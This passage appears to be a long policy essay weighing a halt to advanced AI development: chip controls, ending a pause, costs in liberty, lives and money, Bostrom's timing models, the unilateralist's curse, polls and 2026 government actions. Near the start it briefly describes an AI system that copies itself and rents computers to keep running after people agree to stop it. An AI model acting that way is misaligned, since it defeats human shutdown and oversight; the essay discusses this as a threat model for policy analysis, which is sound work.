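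Creating a dangerous model matters so much because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A company might need 100,000 chips to train a model that anyone could then run on a few. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Developers make many copies during training, so even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. If someone published the model, thousands of people might download it within hours.

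The last of the five is even worse, because a system that could copy itself and rent its own computers might keep running after everyone had agreed to stop it. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND on shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Even these measures might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

Barnett's problem is a version of one that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. When evidence mounted that it might be harming children, carmakers had already designed engines that needed it.

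The argument over timing in AI follows this pattern closely. Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early, while Barnett fears governments will wait too long. AI may also be a harder case than petrol, because countries eventually paid to remove the lead, but no amount of money would recall a model from thousands of computers.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could still correct if they turned out badly. Barnett's proposals apply a similar idea to AI without halting it yet. New chips would have to confirm their location to work. Small customers would rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips, and countries would sell chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept inspections later. Companies would report their chip stocks and what their models can do.

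Barnett admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is. He takes this as a reason to act early, but the same reasoning could justify restrictions at almost any time. It is more convincing for cheap measures such as location checks than for a halt. Early action is also more urgent for chips, which companies keep selling around the world, than for chip factories, which are still few.

### Ending a halt

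The hardwired pause would last about ten years, while the draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

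A ban with a fixed end date might expire before anyone had solved alignment. If the ban instead depended on open conditions, a few people could keep it in place for ever, which is also a worry about the conditions in the 2025 Statement. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI for more than a decade with no predictable end.

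When a halt ended, AI progress could jump because of the overhang of chips and ideas that worries Carlsmith. A comment published by AI Impacts, a research group, explains that AI may be unusual in this respect because computing would keep getting cheaper for other reasons, while most technologies stop improving when people stop working on them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that companies would use the compute freed by a slowdown to serve customers or do safety research. They could switch those chips back to training as soon as the law allowed.

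Suppose a halt lasts five years, and each year the number of chips doubles and efficiency triples. The number of chips would grow by a factor of 32 and efficiency by a factor of 243, making the largest possible training run nearly 8,000 times as effective. At the pace before the halt, with training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the same gain would have taken about three and a half years. After the halt, it could arrive in the few months that one large run takes, leaving little time to notice a problem.

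A successful ban on research would remove most of this jump. With efficiency frozen, the factor of 32 from the extra chips would equal about 16 months of ordinary progress. Inference-only chips would also help, because companies would have few training chips when the pause ended and would have to wait for new ones. However, factories that had spent ten years making AI chips might produce training chips quite quickly.

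Governments could also raise the limit on training in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and test the new models before each increase. They would need to start cautiously, because a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a better model than a run of the same size did when the halt began. Inspectors would have to stay in the data centres after the halt officially ended, or a company could skip the remaining steps.

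## What a halt would cost

Inspectors who could enter any large data centre and question any AI researcher would hold a lot of power, which governments might use for other purposes. Besides this loss of liberty, people would die whom better AI might have saved, investors would lose money, the halt might never end, and anyone who ignored it would gain an advantage over everyone who obeyed. Most of these problems grow the longer a halt lasts, but the advantage from ignoring it shrinks as more countries join.

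### Policing a dangerous technology

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that some technologies could be contained only by watching everybody. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck.

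Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have found the method for themselves. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's metal and glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the punishment, that would be about 8,000 people today.

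Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition now because states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy everything if they could. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true.

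Bostrom concludes that general protection would take both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. Governments would also have to build it in advance, because a blog post explaining a new weapon might leave them only days to react.

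He admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Whether a world state would become a tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that trying to prevent a catastrophe could cause one. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the worst dictatorships of the twentieth century ended. He argues that later leaders lost faith in the system, not that its economic failures brought it down, since Stalin and Mao were perfectly secure while millions starved. The later leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer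 and happier. A regime could shut out the world, as communist Albania did, but it then fell behind countries that might one day overthrow it.

Officials of a totalitarian world state would have no freer country to compare it with, and the state could stagnate forever without falling behind anyone. Caplan expects a world government to begin democratically, perhaps as an agency for some problem too big for one country, but sees at least a modest chance that it would later turn totalitarian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving abroad. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

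That figure covers every route to such a government, so it does not measure how much danger an AI treaty would add. The United States and China would inspect each other's data centres but keep their own armies and laws, so each would still face a country it did not control. A treaty that let its members use force against countries that refused to join would come closer to what Caplan fears.

Caplan accepted that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he didn't think AI was such a case. In the same post, he wrote that only nuclear war, of all the dangers in the book, gave him pause. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% could accept his reasoning and still support a treaty.

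Continuing to develop AI also carries a risk of tyranny. Caplan worried about technologies that would help a regime find hidden sceptics in its own ranks, and AI could now do that by reading officials' messages. Machines that obeyed orders would also make a ruler less dependent on loyal people. A halt might therefore reduce the danger of lasting tyranny in one way while increasing it in another.

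### From a few data centres to every home

Supporters of a halt can reply that watching a few large data centres is very different from watching everyone. This is a good reply for now, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, so the task is more like guarding uranium than confiscating something as common as glass. Under the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, someone with a few powerful chips at home would not face inspection at first. The ban on some kinds of research would be more intrusive, but it would directly affect tens of thousands of people, not billions.

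The reply fails once small machines are enough to train such a model. A good gaming computer does roughly 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. If GPT-6 Astra took about 10^27 operations to train, and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after about 12 years one such computer could train an equally capable model in a year. If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, the wait would be between five and six years, and if they became only 1.2 times as efficient, it would be about 70. These estimates are rough, because home computers have too little memory for the job today but will also get faster.

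From then on, AI would be like the bomb Bostrom imagined people making from a battery and glass, and governments would have to search homes or give up the halt. So how long a halt can last without mass surveillance depends on how well it slows research. The draft treaty would let governments lower its limits as algorithms improve, so inspectors might eventually have to check smaller, privately owned machines. Supporters who reject such inspections need researchers to solve alignment before the inspections become necessary.

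### Lives lost to delay

About 62 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion alive in 2025. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay then costs the lives of 0.76% of the people alive (62 million divided by 8.2 billion), so it saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points. For a delay of D years, the fall in risk has to exceed

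0.76 × s × D percentage points

where s is the share of deaths that AI would prevent.

| Length of delay | AI would prevent every death | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | AI would prevent every death, and 100 billion future people count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.76 points | 0.08 points | 0.06 points |
| 3 years | 2.3 points | 0.23 points | 0.17 points |
| 10 years | 7.6 points | 0.76 points | 0.57 points |

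The last column is low because extinction would prevent future people from ever living, while a delay would not.

Preventing every death is too much to hope for, since some happen in wars, car crashes and places without a clinic. Existing or specialised AI might also find some of the cures during a halt, which would further reduce the number of lives lost to it. A slow rollout of cures wouldn't reduce that number, though, because a year's halt would delay the whole rollout by a year.

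The same arithmetic limits how long a delay an optimist should accept. If someone puts the total risk at 2%, a delay can reduce it by at most two percentage points, so if AI would prevent every death, a delay of more than about two years and eight months is too long. There is far more to gain from a delay if the risk is put at 50%, provided that safety researchers use the time well.

If enough future people count, deaths during the delay hardly affect whether waiting is worthwhile, and the main drawback is that something else might destroy humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the yearly risk from everything else. If pandemics, wars and other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction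 each year, another year of work would have to raise the chance of success by more than about 0.1% of its current value. Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI, and warns that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during an operation but will certainly die soon without it.

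He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

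This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never is also artificial, because developers could wait and make the system safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed share each year. The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

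where p₀ is the starting risk, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. It gives these waits in years:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
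| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The long waits come when the starting risk is high and safety work is neither fast nor very slow. If the work is fast, developers soon finish most of it, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. In the last row, where the risk falls by 10% a year, the model's optimal launch date comes while there is still a 19% chance of killing everyone.

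The model's wait is too short because its formula uses a death rate of one person in 40 each year, when the real figure is about one in 130. Using today's death rate would lower the 19% to about 6% and lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer lies somewhere between, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they grow older.

Bostrom finds that valuing later years less, or being more cautious about risking one's life, usually favours a longer wait, while a much better life after superintelligence favours a shorter one. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently advanced system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow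 to berth". This only works if people can contain the system while they study it, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a pause at that point comes too late.

The best launch date for superintelligence differs from person to person. In the United States, about 5% of 80-year-olds die each year, compared with about 0.01% of ten-year-olds. If superintelligence would prevent these deaths, a year's delay has to lower the risk from launching it by about five percentage points to benefit an 80-year-old, but by only about 0.01 points to benefit a ten-year-old. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

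Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly object that it counts only people now alive. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. When the paper was discussed on the forum LessWrong, several people objected that those now alive also care about their children's future and whether humanity survives. Others pointed out that a bad outcome could be worse than death, or that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics and would not endorse it as the whole. He agreed that progress against ageing would make a longer delay worthwhile.

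The choice of whom to count matters more than any number in the paper. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

### Growth against risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies a similar choice when the main benefit of AI is wealth. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models a planner who decides how many years to use AI. Each year makes people richer and adds to the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being of those who survive.

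The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports Jones's result that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in return for incomes about 50 times as high. This assumes that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe.

The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. If a year of life is now worth six years of spending, and every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, that value rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then, incomes are 55 times as high (e⁴), and the chance that everyone has died is 33% (1 − e^(−0.4)).

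The answer changes greatly under another common assumption, that well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the ceiling is a sixth above today's well-being, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 14%. The assumption seems reasonable, since most people who were already rich would not risk their children's lives for more wealth. But Bostrom notes that if AI also lowers death rates, the risk worth taking in Jones's model is much higher, because the lives saved count against the lives put at risk.

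In Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma*, the yearly risk is fixed, so stopping never makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model so that a pause can improve safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for calculating the best length of pause, and said that pauses were worthwhile in some cases after the code was corrected.

### Money at stake

Investors would lose money well before anyone could measure the effect on growth or lifespans. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% in a year, much of it for data centres ("Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026", Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to late July ("Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates", Fortune, August 2026).

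A halt to training would not make all of this worthless, because customers would still pay to use existing models. Share prices are more exposed than current income because they depend on what investors expect. A simple way to value a company is to divide its yearly profit by the gap between the return investors want and the growth they expect. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and investors want a 10% return. If they expect profits to grow by 7% a year, the company is worth $333 billion. If a halt lowers expected growth to 4%, the company is worth $167 billion, even though its current profit has not changed.

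Falling shares would also affect people who own no AI stocks. Economists often estimate that households cut their spending by a few cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If American households lost $10 trillion, a cut of three cents per dollar would reduce spending by $300 billion, about 1% of the country's output. Bostrom lists recession among the ways a pause could go wrong, because people who expect a poorer future may fight harder over what there is.

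Lost growth would build up more slowly. If better AI would have raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, ten years without it would leave output about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been. Losses in the first years would probably be smaller than these growth rates imply, because most companies have hardly begun to reorganise their work around the models they already have.

Even a small reduction in risk is worth more than these large sums. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, in line with the values American agencies use, lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 a person, more than the average American produces in a year. A halt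 would be worth a severe recession if it achieved this reduction, but not if it left the risk unchanged.

The financial cost may matter more in whether governments choose a halt. The people who would lose most are aware of it and can pay lobbyists, whereas the people whose lives a halt might save do not know who they are. Waiting also makes a halt more expensive, because companies keep investing. A government could reduce the shock by announcing limits years ahead to give investors time to adjust.

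### A halt that never ends

Some philosophers regard a permanent halt as a catastrophe in itself. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom lists extinction alongside permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops most of the technology that is possible. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and thinks that giving up technological progress forever would probably be one. Both argue from the enormous number of good lives that people might live over millions of years, most of which would be lost even if the world stayed as it is now and was comfortable.

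A temporary halt could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares officials to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the date for lifting the halt arrived, waiting a little longer would seem safer. The officials would usually be healthy enough to wait, and by the time they were old, younger ones would have replaced them. Competition normally discourages this kind of delay, but a single international body would have no competitors. The American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines lasted about 30 years.

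Suppose a halt would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. For someone who thinks permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, the halt does more harm than good if it has more than a 10% chance of lasting forever. Someone who thinks stagnation is a tenth as bad could support the halt even if it were certain to be permanent.

There are good reasons to think a ban on superintelligence would be less bad than extinction. People could end a ban after 500 years, whereas extinction is permanent. A ban would also leave other technology free to advance, and nobody knows how far humanity could get without superintelligence. Bostrom also notes Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that genetically engineered geniuses could one day help people build superintelligence safely.

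The worry that a halt would become permanent conflicts with the common objection that any halt would soon collapse, though each could be true of a different kind of halt. A loose agreement might fail within two years, while a world state could enforce a ban for centuries. The danger of permanence is therefore closely tied to the danger Caplan describes, and both are smaller under a treaty between rivals who can each withdraw.

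### When only the scrupulous stop

A halt that leaves some developers out may make it more likely that a careless one builds superintelligence first. For example, five developers might have an equal chance of being first. Four are careful and would each run a 5% risk of catastrophe, while the fifth is careless and would run a 30% risk, so the average risk is 10%. If the four careful developers stop and the fifth carries on, the halt reduces the danger only if the extra time brings the fifth developer's risk from 30% to below 10%.

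Bostrom warns that something similar could happen inside a country. If a government exempted national security from a pause, the work would move from companies to the military, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. Caplan's general advice on dangerous technologies is to give individuals freedom and governments heavy scrutiny, which would also count against such an exemption.

Bostrom's preferred kind of pause largely avoids the problem. The leading developer can use part of its lead to work on safety, then resume before anyone overtakes it. This needs no inspectors and cannot become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. It also cannot last long, because he estimates today's leads at only a few months.

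The argument about careless rivals has a weakness, because the people who run every leading company can believe that they are the careful ones and all keep going for that reason. The argument is most convincing when someone can name a rival that is both close behind and clearly less careful.

Including more countries reduces this drawback but requires more inspection and stronger enforcement. A halt by one company threatens nobody's liberty but may achieve little, while enforcing a worldwide ban on every careless developer requires the most powerful authority. The table compares three policies, and its figures on lives are based on the assumption that AI would prevent every death.

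| Cost | Pacing that delays AI by one or two years | Worldwide halt of ten years | Worldwide ban with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Evaluators inside a few companies | Inspectors in large data centres, limits on research, and perhaps checks on small machines by the end | Searches of private computers sooner or later, unless research almost stops |
| Concentration of power | Regulators gain some control over companies | A few governments gain control over everyone's chips | Highest, especially if a world authority enforces the ban |
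| Lives lost to delay | 62 to 124 million | About 620 million | About 62 million more each year |
| Fall in extinction risk needed to justify those deaths | 0.76 to 1.5 points | 7.6 points | Rises with every year of the ban |
| Money | Slower growth in investment | A sharp fall in AI shares, then lost growth | The same fall, with lost growth that keeps building up |
| Risk of permanence | Low | Moderate, since governments could keep renewing it | High, unless the ban has conditions that people can meet |
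| Gain to those who don't comply | Months | Potentially decisive | Potentially decisive, and easier to obtain as computing improves |

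## Who could decide for humanity

Nobody has the authority to choose between these policies on behalf of humanity. The United Nations General Assembly includes almost every country, but it can only recommend a halt. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto them. China and the United States, which have the leading AI companies, could therefore each block a halt there.

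A collective refusal would have to be a treaty, a set of similar national laws, a decision by the companies, or a norm. A treaty would let governments inspect one another but would bind only those that joined. Separate laws, like the ones many countries passed against cloning babies, are quicker because countries don't have to agree on a text, but a country can repeal its own law without breaking an agreement with other countries. The few companies able to build a superintelligence could decide not to, although an agreement between competitors to hold back products might break antitrust law unless governments allowed it. Under a norm, engineers would regard the work as disgraceful, and a company that wanted to go ahead would struggle to find staff.

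There are signs of such a norm inside the companies. In July 2026 employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September several current employees endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes one of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But a company can replace a few people who leave, and if the most worried leave first, those who stay will be less cautious on average.

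### One builder is enough

It takes only one developer to build a superintelligence, but every developer who could succeed has to take part in refusing. Suppose that five actors could each build one, and that each has a 10% chance of going ahead in any year. The chance that none does is 0.9^5, or 59%, in one year. Over five years it is 0.9^25, or about 7%. In general it is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

where p is each actor's yearly chance of going ahead, n is the number of actors and t is the number of years. For five actors to have a 90% chance of all holding back for ten years, p would have to be about 0.2%.

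The formula assumes that the actors decide independently. If all five always made the same choice, the chance that none went ahead would be 90% in one year and 59% over five years. A treaty with inspections, or control of a chip supplier that they all need, would therefore help a great deal just by making them decide together. An actor that went ahead might also fail, since the others might notice the attempt in time to stop it.

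### The unilateralist's curse

Even actors who care only about the common good would too often go ahead with a project that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why with a simple model. Several actors could each carry out the project alone. Each estimates its value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

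Suppose that the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor will wrongly think the project good about 16% of the time. With N actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.84^N

which is about 50% for four actors, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. No one in the model is selfish or biased. The most optimistic actor simply decides for all the others. Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and had not.

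The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement. If a halt would be good for the world, with a value of +1, and five governments all had to ratify it, there would be a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refused.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the "principle of conformity", under which each actor becomes less willing to act alone (or to block the others alone). The actors could share their evidence, or each could allow for the likelihood that the keenest actor is mistaken. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the curse does not affect fully rational actors. People who cannot do such calculations could defer to a majority vote while still disagreeing. In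 the example with five actors, a vote would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 3%.

The result of a vote depends on who takes part. A vote limited to those able to carry out the project would leave out everyone who had decided against it and so never acquired the ability. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this fault. Bostrom and his colleagues consider including everyone whom the project would affect, and excluding any actor who intends to ignore the result, but they do not settle either point.

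Bostrom and his colleagues also admit that history may not support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The defence of acting alone is convincing for leaks, and for inventions that people could give up if they turned out badly, but it is weak for superintelligence because one bad failure could outweigh any number of earlier successes.

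### What Americans tell pollsters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the most informative poll. The institute, which favours regulation, made American voters choose between pairs of policies and presented most options alongside the strongest objection to each. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, conducted on the September bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a third poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

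| Poll (all 2026) | Who answered | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Required safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Same | Same | Required standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| Same | Same | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
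| AP-NORC, September | American adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In the first poll, 63% supported a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when the alternative was required standards. Someone could therefore cite the same survey to claim that most voters want a ban or that few do. The more reliable result is that voters preferred required standards to a ban, and preferred either to no regulation.

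The results also depend on what people are asked about stopping. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults, very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and they usually preferred to slow it down. This is compatible with 68% support for the September bill, because the bill would ban only superintelligence and let development of other advanced AI resume once there were rules.

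Mentioning benefits or a rival makes stopping less attractive. Most people in the CBS survey expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. But when pollsters ask people to weigh competition with China against safety, people usually choose safety. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In a 2023 poll described in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, most respondents rejected each of the five wordings of the argument that America should have superintelligence before China.

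These polls have two serious limitations. The polls about banning superintelligence come from organisations that favour regulation, while AP-NORC and CBS asked about AI in general. They also cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. People don't necessarily expect to get what they want, either. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, but a majority thought that someone would build superhuman AI anyway.

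### What governments did in 2026

In February the General Assembly voted by 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The panel only writes reports, but the United States voted against it. Its representative said "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

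Twenty-two political leaders called on 21 September for testing AI models before release, shared standards, and talks on a new institution that could verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down research, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

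Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Amodei suggested "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and international cooperation, while the United States opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). American opposition was enough to rule out any binding decision.

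The United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures at home. In September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, but no one can enforce it. The government had already shown in June that it could act quickly, when it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The controls stopped the release of finished models but not the training of new ones.

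Congress has moved more slowly. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for frontier models, which an earlier draft of the package would have replaced with federal rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

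The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would permanently forbid AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could disempower humanity, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), it would also pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department had a review process. That threshold is about a hundredth of what training GPT-6 Astra probably took. The bill was still in committee after the November elections.

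The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments could restrain the companies now by enforcing existing laws, while a treaty would take years. He is right about the delay, but European rules mainly cover models that companies offer in Europe. An American company could lose access to that large market and still train a superintelligence at home.

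### Whether building needs consent

Vox complained in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided "on behalf of everyone else" that AI smarter than humans should exist. People can usually influence a dangerous project near their homes, or at least move away, but nobody could move away from a superintelligence. Some of the people helping to build it also consider the danger high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, although he thinks the risk from present models is low.

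One objection to requiring everyone's consent is that inventors have never asked for it. Printing, cars and the internet changed billions of lives without a vote. If every person had to agree, one person could block anything, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

But consent need not be unanimous. Most countries require a licence for a new drug or a nuclear reactor, and the case for a licence is stronger when the danger is larger and harder to avoid. The argument from consent therefore supports making companies get public permission before they build a superintelligence. It doesn't show that the public should refuse, because a parliament that had heard the evidence could legitimately vote to go ahead. That decision would still expose people in other countries to a risk they could not vote on.

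Altman accepts part of this. He told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He also warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council*, 2026).

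### Whether a few states could impose a ban

A ban by a few powerful countries would also decide for everyone else. A family in Nigeria, for example, might lose a cure because of a vote in which no Nigerian took part. Fithian told Nautilus that a handful of governments could "choke off" the supply of new chips. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", partly through export controls, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

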